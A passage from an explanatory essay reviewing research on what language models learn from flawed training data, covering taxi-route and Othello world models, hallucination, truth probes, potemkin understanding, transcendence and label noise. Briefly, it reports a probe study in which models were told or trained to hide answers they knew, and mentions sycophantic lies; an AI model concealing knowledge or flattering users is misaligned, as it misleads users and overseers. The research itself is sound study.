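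The separating test takes two routes that end in different states and finds the shortest continuations that are legal after only one of them. Recall is the share of these continuations that the model also accepts after that route but not the other. Precision starts from the continuations that the model accepts after only one route, and is the share of them that are legal after only that route.

| Training routes | Merging | Separating: precision | Separating: recall |
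|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest in varying traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The merging test is very strict. With 30 continuations of 80 moves each, a model with an independent 1-in-3,500 chance of error on each move would fail about half its pairs.

The researchers also reconstructed the map implied by each model's routes. Their algorithm used real streets where it could and added a false street when a move required one. The map from the random-walk model had streets with impossible orientations and flyovers across other streets. A map reconstructed from correct routes, with random errors inserted at the model's error rate, was much closer to the real one. The researchers concluded that the model's errors were not just occasional slips from a good map.

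The researchers also forced detours by sometimes replacing the model's chosen move with the legal move it ranked lowest, which caused further failures. The model trained on shortest routes produced valid routes 99% of the time without detours, 66% when they replaced 1% of moves, and 6% when they replaced 10%. The model trained on random walks still produced valid routes about half the time when they replaced 75%.

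Vafa and colleagues found the same contrast in the two versions of Othello-GPT. The network trained on random games scored at least 0.98 on all three measures. The network trained on championship games scored 0.00 for merging, 0.65 for precision and 0.27 for recall. When the researchers replaced a tenth of the moves with random legal ones, the championship network completed 5% of games legally, compared with 97% for the random-game network.

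The Othello comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety, because the championship corpus was also far smaller. The taxi results are more informative. The model trained on varying traffic went through its corpus five times and saw more tokens in total than the random-walk model, yet did much worse. Random walks are terrible directions, but they show a model far more of the city. (They never include an illegal move, so they are not an example of learning from errors.)

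The researchers found similar inconsistencies in language models of the time. GPT-4 solved every seating puzzle for three people when the clues allowed only one arrangement. But when two lists of clues allowed the same arrangements, it accepted the same further clues after both lists in only 21% of cases.

### A good map and a lost taxi

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, averaged the random-walk model's internal activity over the times the taxi was at each intersection. They then subtracted the overall average, which gave them one vector per intersection. They could identify 99.6% of the intersections with at least 90% accuracy by comparing the model's activity on new rides with these averages.

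To test whether the model used this information, they chose pairs of intersections that were each one move from the destination but required different moves to reach it. With the taxi at one intersection, they subtracted that intersection's vector and added the other's. In 93% of 200 scenes, the model then chose the right move for the other intersection. It never chose that move without the edit, and it chose the move in 8% of scenes when they used a random intersection's vector.

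The model also represented the streets. Linear probes predicted with 89% accuracy where a legal move would lead, even from intersections that were not in the probes' training data. A separate pattern of activity tracked the direction of the destination. When the researchers removed this pattern, over 99% of the model's moves were still legal, but it reached distant destinations only 23% of the time, down from 94%.

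The model's routes implied such a bad map because its vectors for different intersections overlap, so noise can obscure the taxi's location when the signal for it is weak. The model has to fit over 4,500 of these vectors into 1,600 dimensions, and 90% of their variation lies in only 244. Researchers call this arrangement superposition. On average, a vector has a cosine similarity of 0.67 with its nearest neighbour, so a signal of strength 500 for the true intersection also gives the neighbour a reading of about 335. Noise would have to add 165 to make the neighbour look like the taxi's location. If the signal drops to 171, the median in the most severe failures, the gap is only about 56, roughly the size of the ordinary noise. The model then favours moves that are legal at some other intersection.

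The signal was weakest when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination. Such positions made up only 0.1% of positions in ordinary rides, but 5.4% in rides like those used to reconstruct the map, where they accounted for 57% of the departures from real streets. This weakens the comparison with random errors. The model's errors clustered in long rides and were often moves that would have been legal at other intersections, so they could easily distort the map more than random errors would.

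The merging test, which Beckmann and colleagues also checked, largely measured how difficult the rest of the ride was. They could read the correct shared intersection from the model's activity after both routes in all 146 pairs, including the 94 that failed the test. When they kept the routes fixed and moved the destination further away, the merging score fell from 0.98 to 0.17, although they could still read the correct intersection from the model's activity in nearly every case.

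Intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar vectors, so when the model confuses two of them, its next move is often still legal. The Othello network in the previous section also tended to group states by their legal moves. But the taxi model's representation still distinguished nearly every intersection, so grouping states by legal moves doesn't show that a model has failed to distinguish them.

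These results show that incoherent outputs don't prove a model's internal map is incoherent. The random-walk model had learned the streets but sometimes lost track of the taxi's location. Interference may not explain all of its failures, though. When the researchers added the correct intersection's vector after every move, the share of rides that stayed on real streets rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, but success with detours rose only from 63% to 72%. Either this repair was incomplete or the detours caused other problems too.

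The reanalysis was less successful with the other two models. The same method reliably identified only 12.7% of intersections in the model trained on shortest routes and 17.1% in the one trained on varying traffic. Editing the position rarely changed either model's moves correctly. A trained linear probe reached 92% accuracy on the shortest-route model, but its directions worked even less well for moving the taxi. That model contains information about the taxi's location, but these edits can't show that the model uses most of it.

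### Errors about arbitrary facts

A taxi model could in principle infer every street from its corpus, but the answers to many factual questions follow no pattern. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) explains why this leads a base model to state falsehoods even if its corpus contains none.

They compare writing a valid answer with recognising one. If a model wrote only valid answers, its probabilities could also serve to classify a proposed answer as valid or invalid. So where no method can classify answers reliably from the available data, a model can't write them reliably either. Roughly,

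rate of wrong answers ≥ 2 × rate of misclassified answers

where the right-hand side refers to an even mix of valid and invalid answers. The corrections to this formula are small when the model's probabilities are well calibrated and each question has many more wrong answers than right ones.

Birthdays are their main example. If a corpus never gives someone's birthday, a model can do no better than spread its probability over the year, and a date sampled from that distribution will be wrong 364 times out of 365. We can estimate from the corpus how often this will happen. Suppose it contains 1,000 statements of birthdays, and 200 of them concern people whose birthday appears only once. By a standard statistical estimate, about 20% of further questions from the same source will concern people whose birthday never appeared. A well-calibrated base model that always gives a date should get at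 least roughly 20% of all the questions wrong.

A model could avoid these errors by writing "I don't know." But people who write about someone's birthday usually know the date, so a base model learns to continue the sentence with a date.

Getting a person's birthday wrong doesn't show that the model lacks the concept of a birthday. It may give a properly formed date that is consistent with the person's age and still have the wrong day. Likewise, a model trained on the court corpus could learn the concept of reasonable care perfectly and still invent a claim's filing date. It can learn the standard from opinions in many cases, but each filing date appears only with its own case.

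### Answers that models rank first but don't give

A model can get a fact wrong even when it has the relevant information. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) sampled 30 answers to each question from versions of Mistral and Llama 3 with 7 and 8 billion weights, respectively. Sometimes a model gave many different answers, as one would expect if it were guessing. In other cases it repeated one wrong answer but occasionally gave the right one.

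Researchers trained linear probes to predict whether an answer was correct from the model's internal activity at the answer itself, for example at the word "Hartford" in a longer sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On trivia questions, the probe for one version of Mistral scored 0.85, where 0.5 is chance. The best method based only on the model's output scores reached 0.75.

They then used the probe to choose among the 30 answers. This made little difference on questions the model usually got right. But accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points in some groups of questions where the model showed no preference for the right answer. So the model's activity contained information about which answers were right, but its own choices didn't reflect it.

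Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, turned this into a definition of hidden knowledge. For a question with a set *A* of correct answers and a set *B* of plausible wrong ones, a scoring method *S* gets

*K* = (number of pairs with *S*(correct) > *S*(wrong)) / (|*A*| × |*B*|)

A model has hidden knowledge if some score computed from its internal activity gives a clearly higher average *K* than every score based on its output probabilities.

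One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. Gemma 2 9B strongly favoured "BMW", perhaps because B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The question had two correct answers and four wrong ones, which made eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer.

| Method of scoring answers | Top answer | *K* |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of writing the answer | BMW | 3/8 |
| Probability of judging the answer true | BMW Group and Volvo Buses, tied | 5/8 |
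| Linear probe | Volvo Buses | 8/8 |

The model never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts, though it did write "Volvo".

Across about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, the probe's average *K* was 40% higher, in relative terms, than that of the best output-based score. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama 3. In about 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced it in 1,000 samples. Choosing answers with the probe raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%, though accuracy could have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates.

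Gekhman and colleagues gave the probe an advantage by training it on labelled answers to other questions of the same kinds, while the output-based scores had no such training. Their definition also requires the probe to beat every possible output-based score, but they tested only three.

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) makes this objection, arguing that in the cases it studied "the knowledge is not hidden". Its test compares a model's scores for "yes" and "no" just before it answers. Without any training, the difference between the two scores reached 0.887 at ranking valid items above invalid ones. For example, a model might score "yes" 3 points above "no" for a valid item and 1 point above for an invalid one. It would answer "yes" to both, but a cut-off at 2 points would separate them. The model loses the information only when it turns its scores into an answer.

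This changes where researchers should look for the information and gives them a quick check to run before training a probe. A wrong answer is still poor evidence that the model lacks the information.

### Probes for truth

The probes in these experiments learned from answers that researchers had marked right or wrong. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, avoided such labels. They gave a model each question with "yes" as the answer and again with "no", and trained a probe to assign these versions probabilities *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ of being true. The probe's training minimised

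(*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term is low when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second penalises probabilities near 0.5. Values of 0.9 and 0.1 give a total of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

This approach is attractive for a corpus with doubtful outcomes, because nobody has to decide which outcomes are right. But truth, what most writers believe, and what a particular judge would decide all flip between the two versions. The formula doesn't specify which of these the probe should track.

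In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) trained probes on labelled lists of simple true and false statements. Probes trained on one list often worked on others, and shifting a model's activity along a probe's direction could make the model treat false statements as true. These results suggested that models might represent truth in one general way.

Later results are mixed. Orgad and colleagues tested probes across ten datasets and found that a probe trained on one dataset rarely did better on another than a method that used only the model's output scores. Transfer worked best between tasks that needed similar skills, such as different sets of factual questions. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reached a similar conclusion with newer small models. By contrast, *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes trained on simple statements also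 worked on logical transformations of them and on short question answering. However, consistent truth directions appeared only in more capable models, and the paper does not settle whether the models use these directions or whether the probes really measure truth.

Part of the disagreement may come from which layer researchers probe. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple facts judged such facts almost perfectly from the fourth layer on. But from the fourth to the tenth layer, they marked almost all true negated statements as false and almost all false ones as true. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both simple facts and their negations. The studies also measure different things, since some test whether a probe can judge statements supplied by a researcher, while others test whether it can detect errors in the model's own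 answers to mathematics problems.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) offers a plausible compromise in which models have both general and domain-specific directions for truth. Its probes transferred well between most domains, including definitions, logic and ethics, but failed on sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear. A probe trained on all the domains together did well, but the domain-specific directions were more effective at changing what the models wrote. Post-training moved the models' representations of sycophantic lying further from those of other kinds of truth and falsehood, so a probe fitted to a base model may not suit the chat model built from it.

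When a probe for truth fails on a new domain, the model may therefore still have the information about that domain. Before using such a probe on wrong verdicts, a researcher should check it against lawyers' labels like those in the first section.

### Correct definitions, wrong applications

The evidence on hidden knowledge suggests that a model can learn more than its answers show. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that correct answers can also make a model seem to have learned more than it has. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked whether the words rhymed, it correctly said they didn't.

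Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work for people because people typically misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. A short list of questions, which they call a keystone, can therefore rule out all of those misunderstandings. For example, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will define it incorrectly and write bad haikus for the same reason. But if a model can misunderstand haikus in ways that no person does, it might pass the keystone and still get other cases wrong. They call this potemkin understanding, after the fake Potemkin villages.

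The study tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, using a correct definition as the initial test of understanding. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to classify examples, write new ones under set conditions, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit the concept. After defining a concept correctly, the models misclassified about 27.5% of the examples and got 40% of both the writing and the editing tasks wrong. The paper gives the classification rate as 0.55 because it doubles the error rate so that guessing scores 1.

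In another experiment, each model wrote an example or a counterexample of a concept and later judged whether what it had written fitted the concept. The table shows the doubled scores converted back to percentages.

| Model | Misclassified examples | Failed writing tasks | Judged its own example differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 38% | 32% |
| Claude 3.5 | 24.5% | 23% | 30.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 39% | 2% |

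Mancoridis and colleagues treat a mismatch between what a model writes and how it later judges it as a sign of an incoherent concept. But GPT-4o wrote a bad rhyme and then correctly rejected it, so it had the information to recognise the error and failed to use it while writing. DeepSeek-R1's results are more worrying because it failed many of the writing tasks but almost never contradicted itself when judging its own examples, as one would expect from a stable misunderstanding.

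The study also has no measured human baseline. Its argument depends on the assumption that people who can define a concept can also use it, but plenty of people can define a Shakespearean sonnet without being able to write one. The researchers respond with examples of errors that a person who understood the concept wouldn't make. These examples are good evidence that some of the errors are strange, but they don't establish how many are. Some of the labels are also disputable, such as whether a Reddit post shows a particular psychological bias.

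A third experiment had models write new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answer them, and grade the answers. Mancoridis and colleagues present the resulting rate of 0.62, or 31% before doubling, as a lower bound on potemkins. The rate is a lower bound only if every inconsistency is a failure to understand the concept. In their example, Claude correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then marked the answer wrong. It may have had a faulty concept of cousins, or it may have miscounted generations, as people often do.

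All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the rates may not hold for current ones. The study still shows that when a model defines a concept well, that is weak evidence that it can apply the concept. For example, a model could learn to recite the legal standard for negligence from the opening paragraphs of court opinions and still apply it badly to the facts of a case.

### Telling a missing concept from an unused one

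Suppose again that a model trained on sound opinions writes the wrong verdict in a new accident case. Several observations would help explain the error.

| What to check | If the concept is missing | If the model fails to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated samples and rewordings | The right verdict is no more common than guessing would make it | The right verdict often appears, or scores higher when the model judges proposed verdicts |
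| Where the errors occur | In simple cases too, perhaps following a cruder rule such as the type of workplace | Mostly in long, unusual or misleading cases |
| A probe on the cases it gets wrong | The probe can't identify careless defendants, though it works on other models | The probe identifies them correctly while the verdict is wrong |
| Correcting the representation | Nothing found in the model's activity changes related answers consistently | The verdict improves, along with related answers such as advice to an insurer |
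| A few examples of a new task | The model learns no faster than one without the relevant training | The model quickly applies the concept to new kinds of accident |

None of these is decisive alone. A probe may fail because it is a bad probe. Two methods of reading the shortest-route taxi model's position, for example, gave very different results. An intervention can also mislead, because a researcher who pushes the right verdict into a model's activity may just be giving it the answer. Checking related answers can help her detect this. If correcting the representation of care changes the verdict but not the advice to the insurer, she has probably found something closer to the verdict than to the concept.

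The comparison also needs cases where the researcher already knows what the model has learned. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) used such cases to study facts. Its probe reads a model's activity as it processes a multiple-choice question, and predicts which answer the model recognises as correct. Across eight models, the probe's accuracy was 70% to 87% on facts the models knew and 28% to 40% on facts they didn't know, compared with 25% for guessing. When Dingeto instructed or trained models to hide answers they knew, recognition stayed between 85% and 93%. After unlearning, which is further training to remove knowledge, recognition fell to the level for facts the models had never known.

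A similar experiment for reasonable care would need a second model, trained on the same corpus without the negligence opinions or anything else that explains the standard. If the original model's activity on the cases it gets wrong resembles the second model's, the original model probably lacks the concept. If it more closely resembles the original model's activity on the cases it gets right, the error probably comes from how the model reaches the verdict.

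## What does a model learn when the errors in its corpus are independent?

The previous section covered a trained model's wrong answers, but "regardless of accuracy" can also refer to errors in the corpus, such as the 100 wrong verdicts. A model can overcome these errors most easily when they are independent, meaning that they differ from writer to writer and don't tend in the same direction.

### The average of the writers

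Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, asked when a model can outperform everyone whose work it learned from. In their theory, *k* writers answer questions. A randomly chosen writer answers each one, and every answer has a score. A model has the lowest loss when its probabilities match those of the corpus, so a perfectly trained model gives answer *y* to question *x* with the average of the writers' probabilities:

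*f̄*(*y* | *x*) = (1/*k*) Σ *f*ᵢ(*y* | *x*)

The model's expected score is therefore the average of the writers' scores, which can't be higher than the best writer's score. If three writers are right 80%, 70% and 60% of the time, the model is right 70% of the time, so it outscores only the weakest writer.

This result assumes that all the writers answer the same mix of questions. If writers wrote more often about what they knew best, the average could be more accurate than any of them. The next section covers that case.

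### What a low temperature changes

Sampling at a low temperature can make the model outperform the best writer. At temperature *T*, a typical product raises each of the model's probabilities to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to sum to 1, so a temperature of 1 changes nothing.

Suppose writers answer a question correctly 40% of the time and give each of two wrong answers 30% of the time. At a temperature of 0.25, the model raises each probability to the fourth power. This gives 0.0256 for the right answer and 0.0081 for each wrong one, so the right answer's share rises to 0.0256 / (0.0256 + 2 × 0.0081), or 61%. If all the errors fall on a single wrong answer, that answer starts with 60%, and the same calculation lowers the right answer's share to 16%.

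| Temperature | Model is right if errors split evenly | Model is right if errors all agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.25 | 61% | 16.5% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 1.7% |

The writers are equally accurate in both columns. The only difference is whether they make the same mistake.

Zhang and colleagues' formal definition of temperature divides the probabilities themselves by the temperature before exponentiating them, whereas the usual method divides their logarithms. With their definition, the model in the first column would be right 43% of the time at 0.25 and 58% at 0.1. Both versions pick the most common answer as the temperature approaches zero, so the difference doesn't affect their main theorem. Under that theorem, a model at a low enough temperature beats every writer if and only if always choosing the most common answer would.

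They give two cases where a model can do better than the writers it learns from. In the first, a single writer knows the right answers but sometimes picks at random, so the model doesn't need many writers. In the second, every writer is an expert on one subject and guesses at random on the others. With ten such specialists, ten equally common subjects and four possible answers to each question, a specialist is right 32.5% of the time. On any question, the right answer gets an average probability of 0.325 and each wrong one gets 0.225, so a model that always picks the most likely answer is always right. Real people rarely guess so evenly outside their own field.

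The writers' average accuracy therefore poorly predicts how accurate a model can be at a low temperature. If the 40% came from being right 70% of the time on half the questions and 10% on the other half, the most common answer would be right on only half the questions. The number of possible answers also matters. A defendant is either liable or not, so all the wrong verdicts in a case are the same, and the right verdict is the most common only if more than half of the judges reach it.

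### Chess players rated up to 1000

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained transformers with 50 million weights on human chess games from Lichess, as Karvonen had done. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players rated up to 1300, and a third on games by players rated up to 1500. The training text included the moves and result of each game but no ratings. Each model then played 300 games against three levels of Stockfish, and lost a game if it couldn't produce a legal move in five attempts.

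At a temperature of 0.001, where a model nearly always picks its most likely move, the first two models reached a rating of about 1500, although the first model's rating is closer to 1450 in one passage of the paper. Both outplayed their sources only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts, and the third model never did at any temperature.

To find where the improvement came from, the researchers compared the moves the first model made at temperature 0.001 over 100 games with moves it could have made at temperature 1 in the same positions. By Stockfish's estimate, the lower temperature raised the chance of winning by an average of only 2.15 percentage points, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This suggests that weak players mostly play reasonable moves and blunder at critical moments, each in a different way.

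They attribute the third model's failure to a lack of diversity. In positions that came up more than 100 times, moves were most varied among players rated up to 1000, less varied among those rated up to 1300, and least varied among those rated up to 1500. They suggest that a 1000-rated player may resemble a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player who makes them. This is plausible but rests on three datasets, and the measurement leaves out most of the middle game, where positions rarely repeat. None of the three models ended up much above 1500, so the reason may instead be that a network of this size can't learn to play much better than that from lists of moves.

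Zhang and colleagues also found that lower temperatures helped several pre-trained language models answer questions about Wikipedia passages. That result supports the general idea, but it doesn't show that the models outperformed their sources, because nobody measured how well the sources would have done. The researchers describe the whole effect as denoising and say they have no evidence of novel abstract reasoning.

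### A hundred unreliable experts

It is hard to know how many chess players would make the same mistake in a given position, so Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, created a corpus in which they controlled every error. They took a network of real facts from Wikidata and replaced all the names with invented ones, so that no model could already know the facts. The resulting network has about 54,500 facts connecting 25,000 people, places and other entities.

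The researchers then simulated experts who each had a fixed probability of knowing the truth about any fact. When an expert didn't know the truth, it held a false belief in which a random entity of the same type, such as another country, replaced the right one. The experts wrote paragraphs of simple sentences about their beliefs, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, on 10 million of these paragraphs.

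When 100 experts each got only 20% of the facts right, the fine-tuned model completed more than 80% of the facts correctly if it always chose the most likely answer. When it sampled at a temperature of 1, its accuracy was close to the experts'.

The result depends on having many experts, because the researchers kept the number of paragraphs the same. With five experts, each would write about 80 paragraphs on every entity and repeat the same mistakes in all of them. At least two of the five would agree on the truth for only 26% of the facts, so the truth would seldom be clearly the most common answer. With 100 experts, about 20 agree on the truth and the rest make many different errors. By the same reasoning, a developer with a doubtful corpus should count independent writers rather than documents, because extra copies of one person's opinion add no evidence.

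### When wrong labels outnumber right ones

Researchers had studied a similar question in image recognition for years. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and added 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one. A tenth of the random labels are right by chance, so the right digit had about 10.9% of the labels and each wrong digit had about 9.9%. Despite this small difference, the best network got 91% of new images right.

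The correct label's lead over the most common wrong label mattered much more than the total amount of error. In another experiment, with 20 random labels per correct one, the researchers made some wrong digits more common than others. Accuracy hardly changed until the most common wrong label was almost as frequent as the right one.

However, errors increase the amount of data a network needs. With 10 random labels per correct one, a network needed 2,000 correct labels (22,000 in total) to reach 90% accuracy. With 50, it needed 10,000 (510,000 in total). So scattered errors can make a concept unlearnable from a small corpus, even if they don't mislead the model. A field with only a few thousand relevant documents may have too few to outweigh the errors.

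Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, established the theoretical limit. If an item has *K* possible labels and errors are spread evenly over the wrong ones, then certain networks approach the best possible accuracy, given enough data, as long as the share of wrong labels is below

(*K* − 1) / *K*

The limit is 50% for two possible verdicts, 90% for ten digits, and 99.9% for 1,000 possible answers. At the limit, every label is equally common, so the data contain no evidence of which one is right.

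### Counting votes or learning a rule

Choosing the majority answer doesn't require a concept. In the experiment with 100 experts, the model could have kept a separate tally for each fact, and nothing it learned about one invented country would have helped it with another. By the four tests in the first section, such a model predicts well, but we have no reason to think it represents more than the tallies.

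Chess is different because most positions after about the fifteenth move are new, so the model has no record of what earlier players did in them. To estimate what players would do, it has to apply what it learned from other positions. Karvonen's probes and interventions suggest that chess models do this partly by representing the board.

The image experiments support the same conclusion. In the main version, each image appeared many times with different labels, so a network could in principle have counted the labels for each one. But when Rolnick and colleagues ran a check with 2,500 correctly labelled images and put the random labels on other images, accuracy was essentially the same. The networks must have combined evidence from different images of the same digit.

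In *To grok or not to grok* (2023), Doshi, Das and colleagues trained small networks on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 97 hours, 90 + 10 gives 3. The networks learned from half of all possible pairs of numbers, and in one set of runs the researchers replaced 35% of the answers with random ones. Each pair appeared only once, so a network could not check an answer against other answers to the same question, except when the training data also included the same two numbers in reverse order.

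Some networks memorised the wrong answers and still got nearly every new pair right. Others, trained with weight decay, which penalises large weights, gave the true sum even for training pairs whose recorded answer was wrong. Their accuracy measured against the recorded training answers fell to about 65%, while their accuracy on new pairs was 100%. For the training pairs with wrong answers, the corpus contained no correct answer to count, so the networks must have learned a rule from the correct examples and applied it to these pairs.

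Doshi and colleagues also found which neurons were responsible for each behaviour in a network that had both memorised wrong answers and learned the rule. Some neurons had weights that rose and fell in regular waves, as the known mathematical solution requires, and others did not. When the researchers switched off the irregular neurons, the network stopped giving many of the memorised wrong answers but could still add. When they switched off the regular ones, it could no longer add new pairs but still gave the memorised wrong answers. This is good evidence that the network represents something about modular addition and uses it, although nobody tested whether it could apply what it had learned to a different task.

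In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) raised the share of wrong answers to 80% on a clock with 113 hours, which still leaves the correct answer 28 times as likely as any particular wrong one. The trained networks did poorly on new pairs. The researchers then broke each neuron's weights down into waves of different frequencies. When they kept only each neuron's strongest wave, the network got nearly every new pair right. When they ran it on the discarded frequencies instead, it still reproduced many of the memorised errors.

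The network had learned the rule even though most of its corpus and most of its output were wrong, so this experiment covers both readings of "regardless of accuracy". The filter does not seem to have supplied the rule. It imposes regular waves on the weights, but the sums come out right only if those waves also line up in a particular way, and in the trained networks they did so before any filtering.

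A bigger limitation is that the filter works only because mathematicians know what a solution to modular addition looks like, and nobody knows what to filter for when the concept is reasonable care. A general method, which selected the neurons with the largest effects, helped much less.

The same experiments cast doubt on a common remedy for label noise, which is to stop training before the network memorises the errors. In Liu and Lu's networks, accuracy on the wrong answers rose slightly earlier than accuracy on the correct ones. They saw a similar order with handwritten digits. In both cases, though, the network processed the whole dataset at every step, which developers of language models never do.

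### Contradictory answers in a language model's corpus

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026), Krestnikov trained transformers from scratch on written solutions to mathematics problems. Each of 5,000 problems appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a solution containing a random error.

A common way to score such a model is to check whether it gives the correct solution a higher probability than one wrong solution. Krestnikov points out that this is misleading when there are many ways to be wrong. Suppose a model only copies the frequencies in its corpus, giving 50% to the correct solution and 5% to each of ten wrong ones. It still passes every comparison. He therefore listed all the errors that his program could have produced for each problem, an average of 12, and measured the correct solution's share of the total probability. On this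 measure, a model that copies frequencies scores 50%.

His largest model in this experiment, with 86 million weights, scored 59%. By the usual comparison it preferred the correct solution 87% of the time, so most of that apparent preference came from how the wrong answers split their share. Zhang and colleagues' theorem assumes a model that fits its corpus perfectly, which would have scored 50%. This model scored 9 points higher because it fitted imperfectly, in a way that favoured the correct solution.

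The preference persisted when he added more wrong solutions. The table covers 4,565 problems, while the 59% figure came from 2,569. On the larger set, the score with one wrong solution was 56%.

| Wrong solutions per correct one | Share for a model that copies frequencies | Measured share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 56.3% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% |
| 4 | 20% | 36.1% |

With four wrong solutions for every correct one, the correct solution's share fell well below half but stayed far above what copying alone would give. Part of this gap came from differences in solution length. When Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length, the gap shrank from 16 points to 11.

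The 86-million-weight model solved 53% of 500 test problems when it always chose the likeliest next token. It solved none of the problems that required several steps of arithmetic, so it must have solved more than 53% of the others.

Smaller models showed no preference for correct solutions in the main experiment. This may be a fault of the measure, because small models assign some probability to solutions that never occurred. Even when the corpus contained no errors, a model with 3.5 million weights assigned the correct answer only 64% of the total probability. Later runs on a related corpus, with up to 3 billion weights, scored between 54% and 57%, so the preference doesn't seem to grow with size.

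These results give only limited support to the compression argument, the idea that a model should prefer correct solutions because one rule covers all of them, while each random error has to be stored separately. Krestnikov at first believed he had shown this, but he withdrew the claim after further experiments failed to separate the effect from the problem with the usual measure. His paper is also a single-author preprint about synthetic mathematics, and he makes no claims about commercial models.

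Cruder errors seem to do even less harm. In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) pre-trained models the size of the smallest GPT-2 on web text mixed with random tokens. When random tokens made up 20% of the data, the loss on clean text rose by only about 1%. Average accuracy on four text-classification tasks was 71.3%, compared with 71.2% for the model trained on clean text.

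However, the gibberish experiment is weak evidence about wrong verdicts. A model can learn to treat gibberish separately because it doesn't look like ordinary text, but an opinion with a wrong verdict looks like any other opinion and contradicts the sound ones. The experiment may show that the overall share of bad text in a corpus is a poor measure of the damage.

### Combining facts from different sources

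A denoised answer is still one that some source gave, so Abreu and colleagues also tested whether a model could answer questions that none of its sources could. They divided their invented facts into clusters and gave each expert one cluster. One expert might know who wrote a film, and another might know which award that screenwriter had won, but neither could say which award the film's screenwriter had won.

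The researchers fine-tuned the 1-billion-weight version of Llama 3.2 on 6 million paragraphs of single facts. To teach it to answer two-step questions, they added 80,000 two-step facts for which one expert knew both steps. They tested it on about 65,000 two-step facts that required two different experts.

The model completed 34% of them correctly. A crude strategy, such as always naming the most common award, would have scored about 20%. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of two-step examples in training, and reached 37% when the researchers also varied the wording of the single facts. It rose above 60% when the model could write down the intermediate name, such as the screenwriter's, before the final answer. Writing down the name made the task easier, because each step then only required the model to recall a fact that some expert had stated.

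Abreu and colleagues explain the result with a version of the compression argument. A model could memorise all 80,000 two-step facts separately, or it could store the 54,500 single facts and a procedure for chaining two of them together. The second option is shorter as long as the procedure takes up less room than 25,500 facts, and only the second option works for new combinations. But the model evidently learned this shorter solution only in part, since it recalled the single facts almost perfectly and still failed on two-thirds of the new combinations when it had to answer immediately.

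Even so, this experiment, unlike the denoising result, shows that the model combined what it learned from different sources. It couldn't have answered by tallying what people had said, because nobody had answered the question. This comes closer to the fourth test, applying a concept to a new task, although the model had practised the same type of question during training.

The experts in this experiment never wrote anything false, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model can correct errors and combine facts at the same time. Errors do more harm when a model has to combine facts. If a model recalled each single fact with 80% accuracy, roughly as in the experiment with 100 unreliable experts, and its mistakes were independent, it would recall both of the facts it needed only 64% of the time.

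## What does a model learn when the errors follow a pattern?

Errors that many writers share don't cancel out the way independent errors can, and a model learns them like any other pattern in the text.

Suppose the court corpus contains 125 cases against careless local employers, and all 100 wrong verdicts come from judges letting these employers off. The judges then got 80% of these cases wrong and every other case right. A model that has learned the legal standard but not this pattern has, at best, an average loss of 0.33 at the verdict, as in the second section. A model that has also learned the pattern can give the wrong verdict a probability of 0.8 in those 125 cases and the right verdict a probability of 1 in all the others, which cuts the average loss to 0.06. Training therefore pushes the model to learn the judges' bias as well as the legal standard.

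A low sampling temperature can remove scattered errors, but it makes errors that follow a pattern worse. A model that always picks the likeliest verdict lets off all 125 careless employers, including the 25 whom the judges held liable.

The model can still learn the concept of reasonable care, because care decides every case except those against local employers. The concept hardly helps predict the verdict in those cases, since local employers always win when they were careful and usually win even when they weren't. If every judge had applied the same wrong standard to everyone, the verdicts would contain no evidence of the right one.

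### One false rule, applied consistently

In one version of the mathematics experiments described in the previous section, Krestnikov made every wrong solution to a given type of problem follow the same false rule. Correct and wrong solutions were equally common in the corpus. Among solutions of equal length, the models gave the correct one between 46.7% and 49.3% of the probability, depending on the size of the model, so they showed no preference for correct solutions. When the errors were random, the largest model had given correct solutions 59% of the probability.

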